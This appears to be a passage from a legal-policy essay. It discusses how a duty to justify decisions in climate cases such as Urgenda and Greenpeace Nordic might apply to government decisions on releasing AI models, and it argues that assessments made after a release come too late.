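Such a duty can also produce the missing evidence. In *Urgenda*, the judges asked the Dutch state for a calculation that ended up supporting the claimants. Greenpeace claimed in *European human rights court sets climate limits for the oil industry* that no new oil or gas project on the Norwegian continental shelf met the new standard. If so, the duty already has practical consequences, even though Norway won the case.

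The reply only partly answers the sceptic. If the ministry investigates thoroughly, publishes an honest estimate and accepts a risk that the foundation considers outrageous, a court without a benchmark would probably have to let that decision stand unless it was plainly unreasonable. The duty to justify therefore works best against governments that are careless or evasive.

Timing also matters more for some AI decisions than it did for Norway's licences. The Strasbourg judges could accept a later assessment because no oil would flow before it. But once a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download, a government cannot recall the copies, so an assessment after the release would come too late to prevent misuse. A court that applied *Greenpeace Nordic* to AI would therefore have good reason to be stricter about timing.
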